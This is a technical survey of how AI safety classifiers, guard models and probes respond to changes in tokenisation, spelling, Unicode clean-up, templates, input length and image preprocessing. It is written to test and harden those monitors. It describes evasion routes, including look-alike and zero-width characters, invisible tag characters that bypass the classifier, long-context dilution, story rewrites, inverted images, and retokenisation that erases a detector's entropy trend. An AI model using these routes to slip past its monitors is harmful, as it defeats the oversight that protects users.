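Unlike a change of batch size or number format, a change of tokenisation alters the model's input, even if a reader sees no difference in the text. A tester can split the same string into different tokens, change the spelling while keeping the meaning, or use another tokeniser on the same text. These changes need separate tests, because a classifier that correctly classifies text with unusual token splits may still fail on typing errors.

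Almost all the evidence comes from five studies of general language models and embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. None measured a safety classifier. *TokenBreak* (2025) studied text classifiers, including those that screen the input to language models, and found that misses depend on the family of tokeniser the classifier uses.

### How tokenisers split a word

Most tokenisers learn a vocabulary of common character strings from a large collection of text. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which GPT-2 and Llama 3 use, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. It splits a new word by applying the same merges in the order it learned them.

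WordPiece, which the older model BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it picks the merge that makes the training text most probable. It splits a word by taking the longest token that matches the beginning, then repeats this on the rest. Unigram instead starts with a large set of candidate tokens, gives each a probability, and discards those whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text. It then splits a word into the sequence of tokens whose probabilities have the largest product.

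Tokenisers that share a vocabulary of single letters plus "th", "in", "ing", "no" and "not" can split the word "nothing" differently. A BPE tokeniser that learned the five longer tokens in that order joins t and h, builds "ing", and then joins n and o. It can't form "not", because the t is already part of "th", so the result is no-th-ing. WordPiece takes "not" first and produces not-h-ing. Unigram's result depends on the token probabilities. If "no" and "not" are equally likely, it picks no-th-ing when "th" is more probable than "h", and not-h-ing when "th" is less probable.

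Even this tiny vocabulary allows 15 ways to spell "nothing", including as seven single letters, and all of them decode to the same string. A text of ten such words has about 577 billion valid token sequences. The tokeniser always produces the canonical one, and language models are normally trained almost entirely on canonical sequences.

### The same string with another segmentation

A model can receive a non-canonical tokenisation by accident when a server tokenises the chat template and the message separately, or when a developer changes the tokeniser after training, for example by removing rarely used tokens to save memory.

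A guard that runs as a separate model usually receives text and splits it with its own tokeniser, so an odd segmentation in the main model's input does not reach the guard. The segmentation can still affect an activation probe, because the probe reads activations that the main model computed from those tokens.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, retokenised the questions in 20 benchmarks and gave them to three instruction-tuned models. They split the text either into single characters or at random, sampling from all segmentations that split the canonical tokens further. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar test on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as a 10% loss.

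| Model | Test | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 benchmarks | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 benchmarks | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20 benchmarks | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B lost about twice as much in the multilingual test. The tasks and sampling also differed, so language may not explain the whole gap. Within the multilingual study, however, losses were comparatively small in English and larger in languages whose words normally take more tokens. A safety team that tests retokenisation only in English will probably underestimate the problem.

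Averages of relative accuracy can make a model look more robust than it is. In Zheng and colleagues' test, random segmentation lowered Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 86.2% to 67.0%. The model kept 78% of its original accuracy, but random guessing would score about 50%, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The same problem can arise with safety classifiers, which also give yes-or-no verdicts. Neither study reports how many individual answers changed.

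Splitting text into smaller tokens makes the sequence longer, and length alone can disrupt a classifier, as the averaging probe in the first section showed. To separate the effect of length from that of token boundaries, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task using only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the performance loss remained in most languages, so moving the boundaries also reduces performance.

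#### The training stage at which robustness appears

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, responded very badly to prompts split into characters. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, at most 32% of the words in the models' output were among the 10,000 most common English words. One base model answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the model on example instructions and responses.

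The team retrained a small Llama model several times, changing one part of the fine-tuning each time to see which mattered. With the usual chat template, 79% of the words in the model's responses were common English words, compared with 7% with no template between instruction and response. A plain "Question" and "Answer" format also worked, so the model seems to need a clear marker that the prompt has ended and that its own text need not imitate the prompt's style.

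The base model could apparently still interpret the prompts. It repeated a retokenised word correctly 91% of the time, against 92% for the instruction-tuned version. But when given a retokenised word and a misspelled one and asked which was misspelled, the base model was right 48% of the time and the tuned model 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Tuning seems to have trained the model to reply fluently to text that it still processes as misspelled.

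This matters for detectors that read a model's internal state. If the model represents a retokenised prompt much like a prompt full of typos, its activations may change substantially even though its answer stays sensible. Ghosh and Jyothi provide more direct evidence. They represented each sentence by the final-layer hidden state of its last token and looked for its translation by finding the nearest sentence in another language. Retokenising the sentences made this search less accurate for all three models. Gemma was especially sensitive, although it had lost the least accuracy under random segmentation.

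Manifold trajectory kinetics, the detector that ranks stored prompts by their distance from a new one, also compares the hidden states of last tokens, but at every layer. A model's ability to answer retokenised questions is therefore poor evidence that the detector will still find the same nearest prompts. A developer could test this by drawing several random segmentations of each prompt, leaving the template's markers intact, checking that each segmentation decodes to the original string, and counting the changed verdicts as in the paired tests of the previous section.

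### The same meaning with another spelling

A typing error changes the string that the tokeniser splits. If someone types "nothjng", the BPE tokeniser from the earlier example returns no-th-j-n-g, with three tokens in place of "ing".

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compares character replacement with word deletion across five tokeniser families. Replacing a given share of a text's characters changed 4 to 10 times as much of the token sequence as deleting the same share of its words.

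Four encoders were trained with the same recipe to score how similar two sentences are. Three used subword tokens, and the fourth, CANINE, took single characters as input. When each character in the test sentences had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one, CANINE's correlation with human ratings fell to 70% of its value on clean text, and the subword models' correlations fell to between 49% and 55%. Deleting 10% of the words instead left all four models at 85% to 90%.

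The comparison supports the team's explanation, since a model that reads characters has no larger tokens to break up. But it includes only one character-level model, and that model's original training also differed from that of the others. The noise was also heavy enough to put an error in about 41% of five-letter words. Ordinary typing has far fewer errors, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a deployed classifier will fail.

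Models responded very differently to the same typing errors. Across nine embedding models, the spread in retained performance was 14.2% of the average under character noise and 2.2% under word deletion. Among models that shared a tokeniser, the spread under character noise fell to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. The pattern was weaker in 18 language models, with a spread of 4.8% for characters and 2.0% for words. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a guard tolerates typing errors because another guard with a different tokeniser did.

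The number of changed tokens is only a rough guide to how an edit affects the classifier, so it can't replace running the classifier again. For the same amount of change in the tokens, editing whole words moved the model's representation about three times as far as editing characters, probably because removing a word usually removes some meaning.

Deleting words is a poor invariance test for a safety classifier because removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and removing the one dangerous word can make a harmful request harmless. Spelling changes are safer, but someone should still read a sample, since heavily damaged text may no longer contain a request.

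### The same text with another tokeniser

Researchers cannot test a new tokeniser by simply attaching it to a finished classifier, because the model has learned a vector for each token in its old vocabulary, and the same token number may stand for a different string in the new one. In practice, changing the tokeniser means using a different model, with different training data and often a different architecture, and any of these differences could explain a changed verdict.

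In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by training 14 language models that varied only in their tokeniser. Each model has about a billion parameters besides its token vectors and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The models had the same starting values wherever their vocabularies overlapped. The team tested them on simple questions such as "The capital of France is" and on altered versions that native speakers wrote in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The alterations include typing errors, missing accents, mistakes from scanning software, scientific notation and decorative Unicode letters.

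The table shows the relative loss of accuracy for six of the 14 models. The last column leaves out the questions in decorative letters and averages the other ten categories.

| Tokeniser | Method | Noise in English | Noise in other languages | Average | Average without decorative letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | looks ahead before choosing a token | 10% | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| ByT5 | single bytes | 14% | 18% | 22% | 19% |
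| XGLM | Unigram | 12% | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 18% | 22% | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 14% | 21% | 25% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 15% | 24% | 26% | 23% |

XGLM has a clearly better overall average than Llama 3.2, but the entire advantage comes from decorative letters, which XGLM's Unicode clean-up turns into ordinary ones before tokenisation. WordPiece, Unigram and BPE give such similar results that the choice among them is probably not what matters most.

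TokenMonster had the smallest relative loss of accuracy, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps, because it limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. Many other tokenisers use one token for "hello" at the start of a text and another for "hello" after a space. However, TokenMonster's model was also less accurate on the unaltered questions.

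A larger model did not help much. Versions of Llama 3.2 with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. Reading text as bytes gave some protection against noise but made every input much longer, which requires more computation.

The models were trained on equal numbers of tokens but different amounts of text. ByT5's tokens are so short that 100 billion of them covered about 100 gigabytes, whereas the same number from the Gemma 2 tokeniser covered 471. The team retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness. The test also has only 40 original questions in each language, apart from the mathematics and science sets, and the questions are very easy, so they resemble the work of a safety classifier only loosely.

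The 14 models are public, so a team could properly test safety classifiers by fine-tuning each model on the same labelled prompts and counting how often the resulting classifiers disagree. The team should also train two classifiers with the same tokeniser but different random seeds, to measure how much disagreement the seed alone causes.

### What retokenisation does to a rank-based trend

The detector by Nikolenko and colleagues uses Kendall's τ to measure the trend in entropy along a prompt. An earlier example showed that splitting one token can weaken this trend, and splitting every word can remove it.

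Suppose three words, each a single token, give entropies of 5, 4 and 3. All three pairs fall, so τ is −1. Now split each word in two. The new entropies in the middle of the words are low, perhaps 1, 2 and 1.5, and those at the ends stay exactly as they were. The sequence becomes:

1, 5, 2, 4, 1.5, 3

In the new sequence of six entropies, 8 of the 15 pairs rise and 7 fall, so τ is now +0.07. The downward trend has disappeared, although the text and the original entropies are unchanged. The share of downward steps, which the same detector can use as a feature, falls from 2 out of 2 to 2 out of 5.

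The invariance proof for comparison rules doesn't apply here, because no function applied to each old value can turn three entropies into six.

The same calculation works for longer texts. Let m words each split into two tokens, and suppose every entropy in the middle of a word is lower than every entropy at the end of one. There are m(2m − 1) pairs in total. The m² pairs that compare a middle with an end nearly cancel, leaving a surplus of m rising pairs. Writing τ_end and τ_mid for the trends among the ends and among the middles, the new value is:

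τ_new = (1 + (τ_end + τ_mid)(m − 1)/2) / (2m − 1)

For a long text this approaches (τ_end + τ_mid)/4. If the entropies in the middle of words have no trend, splitting every word in two shrinks τ to about a quarter of its value. For a 50-word prompt, a τ of −0.6 becomes −0.14. A detector that flags anything below −0.4 would no longer flag the prompt.

A single extra token has a much smaller effect. If the existing entropies stay the same, adding one position to a sequence of n can change τ by at most 4/(n + 1), which is 0.36 for n = 10 and 0.04 for n = 100. A stray split where the template meets the message can therefore affect short prompts the most.

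A developer could try to repair the detector by using only the entropies at the ends of words. In the example, this restores the values 5, 4 and 3. In a real model those values would change too, because the activations at the end of a word depend on the tokens before it. The repair therefore restores the number of comparisons but not necessarily their results. Languages written without spaces would need a different rule for choosing positions.

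The simplest way to protect an input probe against non-canonical segmentations is to decode the whole prompt to text and tokenise it again in one piece before the model runs. This makes the segmentation canonical without new training. It can't help with misspelled text or a new tokeniser, because these change the canonical sequence.

### Training on randomly sampled tokenisations

Another remedy is to train the model on many segmentations of the same text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing method, StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token at random and splits it into two smaller tokens.

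StochasTok cannot produce every segmentation, because it works by repeatedly splitting a token into two tokens from the vocabulary. For example, it can't split "revolution" into re-vol-ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. It also produces some segmentations more often than others. The team therefore built Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all segmentations of the whole text that are a given number of edits away from the canonical one.

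They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. They trained some versions only on canonical tokens and others on ten random segmentations of each of 10,000 examples. The table shows the results for a moderate setting, which adds half as many splits as the text has tokens.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical tokens | Change with random segmentation |
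|---|---|---|
| Canonical tokens only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

Training on random segmentations almost removed the loss and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary input. It adds work during training but none when the model runs.

The team also searched for the worst segmentation by starting from one segmentation, trying its neighbours, and keeping whichever most favoured a wrong answer. This reduced the accuracy of the canonically trained model from 94% to 6.1%. The model trained with Uniform-K still answered 69.6% of the questions correctly. It lost about a quarter of its accuracy, although it had lost almost none under random segmentation, so results on random segmentations are a poor guide to the worst case.

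The canonical result is worrying for safety classifiers because many of them, much like the model that lost 29.8 points, are language models fine-tuned on a fairly small, clean set of examples. But questions about letters within words probably depend on tokenisation far more than questions about harm do.

The other training experiment was less encouraging. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned a model on up to 30 segmentations of each of 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all their languages. With the best mix, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random ones. However, the relative loss from retokenisation was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after it, so the model had not become less sensitive to segmentation, although they call the result effective mitigation. Training on 30 identical canonical copies gave a slightly higher relative loss of 9.4%,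 so variety at least prevented fine-tuning from making the model more sensitive.

The two experiments differ in model, task and amount of data, and it's hard to say which result would hold for a harm classifier. A developer can find out with little compute by fine-tuning the classifier both ways and running the same paired test on each version.

A guard that relies on a prompt, with no training, has the weaker option of including randomly retokenised examples in that prompt. Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples before each question. On the letter questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 13.6 points under random segmentation when the examples were tokenised canonically, and 5.9 points when StochasTok had split them. The gains on general benchmarks were mostly small.

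The equivalent remedy for spelling errors is to train on misspelled text. Tao and colleagues replaced half of one embedding model's training pairs with pairs containing a clean and a noisy version of the same sentence. At 10% character noise, the model then kept 59% of its performance, up from 52%. Training on character noise did not help against other kinds of noise.

#### What the theoretical bound says

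Steger and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much retokenisation can change a model's output. For each input, take the largest change that any segmentation within k token edits can cause, then average this over inputs. For a simplified model with one transformer layer, the average is at most:

γ = √2 ‖W‖ (d/(d − 1))² C₁C₂ √k

Here W is the matrix of token vectors, d is the length of each vector, and C₁C₂ measures how strongly the attention layer can amplify a change in its input. For a realistic d, such as 2,048, the squared fraction is almost exactly 1 and can be ignored. The limit grows with the square root of k, so increasing the number of allowed edits from 4 to 16 doubles it.

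The formula has no term for the training method, so training on random segmentations can lower the limit only if it makes ‖W‖ or C₁C₂ smaller. The team found that such training brought the vectors for neighbouring segmentations closer together, which suggests a reduction in one of these quantities. However, they scaled all vectors to the same length before measuring the distances, so the measurement can't show that ‖W‖ itself shrank.

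The bound also can't certify that a classifier's verdict on a given prompt will survive retokenisation. That would require showing that no segmentation could move the score across the threshold, but γ limits only an average over inputs, and a single prompt can exceed it. Real classifiers also have dozens of layers. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect damage to grow with the number of edits, which the experiments also show.

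### Characters per token as a warning signal

BPE gives common strings their own tokens, so ordinary English takes relatively few tokens, while encoded or scrambled text splits into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this difference to filter prompts, dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flagging the prompt if the result is too low. In one of its examples, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter substitution, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

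The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. The best threshold ranged from 2.69 characters per token for the Qwen 3 tokeniser to 2.92 for GPT-4o's, and accuracy over all 120,000 texts ranged from 99.7% to 99.9%. The filter needs no training beyond setting the threshold, and it adds almost no computation because the system has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

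The filter's false alarm rate is less impressive than its accuracy. The paper doesn't report the rate, but it can be estimated from the results for separate encodings. With each tokeniser, the filter was equally accurate on four of the five encodings, and this shared accuracy ranged from 99.4% to 99.8% across tokenisers. This is probably because the filter caught practically all the encoded texts and made its errors on the ordinary prompts, which were the same in every comparison. If so, it flagged roughly 0.4% to 1.2% of the ordinary prompts, since they made up half of each comparison. That is 4 to 12 times the 0.1% that a public service might allow.

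The ordinary prompts were also all in English. Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, and the filter confused it with encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan fix this with a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which breaks many non-Latin characters into several tokens. For instance, the three characters of the Chinese greeting 你好吗 become six tokens. If decoding the tokens one at a time gives more characters than the text contains, the text is probably in another script, and the filter can treat it separately. They did not test encoded text in such scripts, and this separate treatment may let it through.

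A short encoded passage within an ordinary prompt hardly changes the prompt's average number of characters per token. The proposed solution is to compute this average over a sliding window of about five tokens. But each additional window is another chance for a false alarm, and ordinary prompts contain plenty of serial numbers, web addresses and fragments of code. The proposal includes an example of the window at work but no false alarm rate for it.

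A low number of characters per token shows only that a text is unusual for the tokeniser, so it makes more sense to send the prompt to a stronger classifier than to block it. The threshold is specific to one tokeniser and needs refitting after any change. If the average number of characters per token across a service's traffic jumps on the day of a software update, the update has probably changed the tokenisation, and the operator has a reason to rerun the paired tests.

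## Testing changes of preprocessing in text and images

Software usually changes a prompt several times before a tokeniser splits it, and an image several times before a classifier receives the pixels. Some of these steps make a classifier exactly invariant to certain changes in the original input. If clean-up turns two versions of a text into the same string, every later stage receives the same input and the classifier produces the same result, apart from rounding noise. This works for any classifier, whether or not it uses ranks. However, each clean-up step also discards distinctions that sometimes carry meaning.

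### What each text step repairs and what it can destroy

| Step | What it repairs | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation | Full-width letters, or two encodings of é | 2⁵ can become 25 |
| Replacing look-alike characters | A Cyrillic "а" in an English word | The Russian word сор ("litter") becomes "cop" |
| Removing invisible characters | A zero-width space that splits a word | A family emoji falls apart into separate people |
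| Lower-casing | Random capitals | CO (carbon monoxide) and Co (cobalt) become the same |
| Collapsing whitespace | Double spaces and stray line breaks | Python code loses its indentation |
| Applying the chat template | Unclear boundaries between speakers | Wrong markers can present the user's words as the assistant's |
| Truncation | Inputs too long for the classifier | The harmful passage can be in the part that was cut |

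Unicode can represent é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical but consist of different bytes, so a tokeniser may split them differently. NFC, a standard clean-up procedure, takes such characters apart and recombines them, so both versions of é become the single character. NFKC also replaces special forms with plain ones. It turns the ligature ﬁ into the two letters "fi" and the superscript in 2⁵ into an ordinary 5, while NFC leaves both unchanged.

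The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines these forms so that equivalent strings have a single binary representation. It recommends that programs always treat the two versions of é as equal, but suggests NFKC only for loose matching. NFC is therefore a safe default for almost any classifier. Whether to use NFKC depends on the traffic, and it is riskier for a service that answers mathematics questions.

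Unicode normalisation does not change a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. Developers use a separate table of look-alikes to convert them. Applying the table only to words that mix alphabets would leave ordinary Russian words like сор intact.

### The order of the steps and who receives the result

A clean-up procedure f is idempotent if running it twice gives the same result as running it once, so f(f(x)) = f(x) for every text x. A company may clean the text at the entrance to its network and again inside the classifier. If the procedure isn't idempotent, removing one of those passes can change the classifier's input.

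The order of the steps can break idempotence. Suppose a text contains a space, a zero-width space and another space. If the software collapses double spaces first, it finds none, because the zero-width space separates the two ordinary spaces. It then removes the zero-width space and leaves a double space, which a second run would collapse. Removing invisible characters first solves this.

Look-alike characters cause a similar problem. Russian textbooks mark stress with an accent, and Unicode has no single character for a Cyrillic "е" with an acute accent, so NFC leaves the letter and the accent separate. If a later step replaces the letter with a Latin "e", a second run of NFC would combine the two into "é". Running NFC again at the end solves this. Testing for idempotence requires no classifier or labels, because the tester only cleans a large sample of text twice and compares the strings.

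The classifier and the model it protects should receive the same processed text. Unicode includes invisible "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters. If preprocessing deletes them from the classifier's copy but not the model's, the model can receive a whole sentence that the classifier does not. Truncating only the classifier's copy has the same effect.

It is simplest to clean the text once and send the result to both the classifier and the model. However, heavy cleaning can remove indentation that a model needs to help with programming, or superscripts that it needs to help with mathematics. A developer could instead clean the shared text lightly, make a second, more heavily cleaned copy for the classifier, and flag the prompt if either copy scores too high. This doubles the classifier's computation, and the false positive rate can rise to as much as the sum of the rates on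 the two copies. An activation probe always works from the text the model received, so there is no mismatch between their inputs, but heavier cleaning can help the probe only if the model receives the cleaned text.

### Normalising at inference and normalising the training data

The most detailed evidence on where to put Unicode clean-up comes from a different task, distinguishing text written by AI from text written by people. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained a classifier on 1.55 million English texts. Their clean-up replaces look-alikes, simplifies punctuation, strips accents, removes invisible characters and collapses whitespace. (Stripping accents does little harm in English, but the same operation would delete many vowel signs in Hindi.)

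They applied this clean-up to the training data, the test texts, both or neither. They tested the classifier on the hidden part of RAID, a benchmark with 672,000 test texts, many altered to evade detection. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that the classifier caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Training texts | Test texts | Caught, unaltered texts | Caught, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
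| Normalised | Raw | 95.28% | 79.48% |
| Raw | Raw | 97.17% | 93.78% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 95.44% | 94.52% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.98% | 96.57% |

Two of the alterations, look-alike characters and zero-width spaces, caused almost all the damage. When trained on normalised texts and tested on raw ones, the classifier caught 11.05% of the texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw texts instead raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalising both the training and test texts raised the two rates to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered texts, because normalisation removed the alterations completely.

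Normalising the training data unintentionally shrank it. RAID contains many altered copies of the same texts. Normalisation undid the alterations, which made some copies identical, and the software discarded them as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 rows, only 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The classifier was therefore never trained on those alterations. It was also trained on less data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of the lost rows.

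Classifiers trained on raw text outperformed those trained on normalised text by 14.3 points when the test texts were also raw, but by only about 2 points when the test texts were normalised. Mady and colleagues trained each version once, and in a separate check, three runs that differed only in their random seed spanned 10.68 points on the same measure. They consider differences of a few points indicative only. A second set of four classifiers, with handmade features added, showed the same pattern with a 7-point advantage, so training on raw text probably does help. But the case for normalising at inference is much stronger than the case against normalising the training data.

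Clean-up at inference made practically no difference on two other benchmarks without Unicode alterations. This suggests that it has little downside on ordinary English text, at least for this task. For a harm classifier, the downside could be larger if clean-up removes a distinction like the one between CO and Co, and the benefit could be larger if a single altered word carries the harmful meaning. Clean-up should still help a harm classifier for the same reason, because subword tokenisers also break altered words into unfamiliar pieces there. The XGLM tokeniser in the previous section also benefited from cleaning up decorative letters before splitting the text.

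### Chat templates, policy wording and style

A guard model's chat template usually contains the safety policy as well as the markers for each speaker. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested five guards on 1,445 prompts in seven templates. Five of the templates were the guards' own, so each guard was also tested with templates meant for the others.

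| Guard | Accuracy, own template | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| Nemotron 8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% |

No guard did best with its own template. For the first two, the range is about 15 prompts, which could be noise because the guards sampled their answers and Young ran each prompt only once per template. ShieldGemma's 20.7-point range is too large to be noise. The software could not parse Nemotron's answers as verdicts in 13% to 21% of cases. The ranges are differences in accuracy, so the number of individual verdicts that changed could be much higher.

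*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested smaller changes than swapping in another guard's template. It studied safety judges, which are language models that read a written policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the actions safe or unsafe. The researchers kept the record fixed and reworded the policy, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the same meaning. They also ran the original prompt three times to measure the noise floor, which they subtracted from the flip rate.

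| Judge | Flips when rerun | Extra flips after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips had nothing to do with the rewording, but without the reruns it would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to wording. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front caused the most extra flips, with 9.1% for DeepSeek. Gemini often returned a badly formatted answer, and counting every such answer as a flip raises its figure from 7.6% to 26.6%. A tester should decide beforehand what a missing verdict means, because the deployed system will have to handle it.

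Irrelevant details in the policy, such as version numbers and audit dates, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, though its rerun rate of 6.8% could account for much of it. This matters for chat templates that insert the current date. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the judges did respond to the policy's content.

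The style of a text can also affect how a classifier labels it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human annotators gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. Bullet points had little effect on the classifiers. Stories raised the share of harmful responses that HarmBench's classifier missed from 12% to 36%, and the share that ShieldGemma 9B missed from 50% to 70%. WildGuard's share rose from 2% to 12%, but that is only five more misses and may not be statistically significant. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. Rewriting a response as a story also changes most of its words, so this test can't show how a classifier would respond if software only removed the line breaks.

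None of these tests isolated letter case. RAID includes texts with swapped capitals, which lowered the AI-text classifier's performance by about a point at most, but that is weak evidence about guards. Changes of case are easy to test because a tester can generate them automatically and exclude the few prompts whose meaning depends on case.

### Long inputs and truncation

Cutting the start of a conversation can remove the context that makes the last message harmful, and cutting the end can remove the last message itself. But keeping the full text can also make guard models miss harmful content. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful and harmless examples within neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at two levels of strictness. On average, the share of harmful examples that the guards caught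 fell by 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless examples they passed fell by only 1.3.

The losses varied widely. WildGuard fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, whereas GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a 20-billion-parameter guard, fell from 83.7% to 68.9%. Some of WildGuard's loss at the longest length came from unparseable answers, which counted as errors.

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful example instead of Wikipedia text. The average TPR fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with the copies and from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia text. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, as with the averaging probe in the first section, although these guards do not explicitly average anything. One reason is that the guard's attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

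Another of their experiments is close to a test of truncation. They restricted which part of the input was visible to six guards. The TPR rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when only the harmful passage was visible, and fell to 24.0% when the same amount of random filler was visible instead. Truncation can thus help or hurt, depending on whether it keeps the harmful passage, and a rule that always cuts the same end does so regardless of where that passage is.

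A guard can check a long input in overlapping windows. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that reads 4,096 tokens at a time, moves forward by 2,048, and flags the input if it classifies any window as unsafe. An input of 10,000 tokens needs four windows. Any passage of up to 2,048 tokens fits inside at least one window, but a harmful request spread over a longer stretch may not.

If 0.1% of harmless windows trigger a flag, up to 0.4% of harmless four-window inputs will. A developer should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each whole input, not the scores of separate windows.

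### How resizing, colour conversion and compression change pixels

A grey pixel is usually a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Here is a patch of eight pixels:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| 20 | 40 | 90 | 80 |

Suppose a rule checks whether pixel A, at the top left, is brighter than pixel B, at the top of column 3. The last two rows below show the image shrunk to half its width and height, so that each block of four pixels becomes one.

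| Change | A | B | Is A brighter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 80 | Yes |
| Add 30 to every pixel | 150 | 110 | Yes |
| Multiply every pixel by 1.5 | 180 | 120 | Yes |
| Add 180 to every pixel | 255 | 255 | Tied |
| Shrink by keeping one pixel per block | 120 | 80 | Yes |
| Shrink by averaging each block | 50 | 85 | No |

The first two brightness changes preserve the comparison because both pixels pass through the same strictly increasing function. The larger change doesn't preserve it because pixel values are capped at 255, so both pixels end up equal. Averaging reverses the comparison because each new value also depends on the neighbouring pixels, so the proof for comparison rules doesn't apply.

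If every pixel in the left block were brighter than every pixel in the right one, averaging within each block would keep the left one brighter. Some common resizing methods, such as bicubic interpolation, also use pixels further away and give some of them negative weights, so they might reverse the order even then.

A designer could compare the average brightness of larger regions instead of single pixels. These averages hardly change when software shrinks an image by averaging, but a nonlinear brightness correction can reverse their order, as with the token averages discussed earlier. Such a correction preserves the order of single pixels, but shrinking the image can change it. The better choice therefore depends on which change is more likely.

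A common formula for converting colour to grey is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, which turns pure red into 76 and pure blue into 29. Some image libraries store the channels in the order blue, green, red. If a developer overlooks this, red becomes 29 and blue becomes 76, so blue looks lighter than red instead of darker.

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A pattern of strength 13 becomes 10 if the rounding step is 10, but disappears if the step is 30, because its strength is rounded to 0. Fine patterns usually have larger steps, so compression removes fine texture first, and strong compression makes the edges of the blocks visible. Compression can also easily change which of two pixels with similar values has the higher value.

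### What tests of image filters have covered

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a harm classifier for images under JPEG re-encoding or a change of resizing method, even though messaging apps and websites routinely re-encode and resize uploaded images.

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Old Tricks, New Models*. They altered pornographic images and submitted them to three commercial filters. They drew 1,000 images from a public dataset and, for each filter, kept those it had flagged before alteration. The table shows the share of these that the filter passed as safe after alteration.

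| Change | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to grey | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Reorder the colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Invert the colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |

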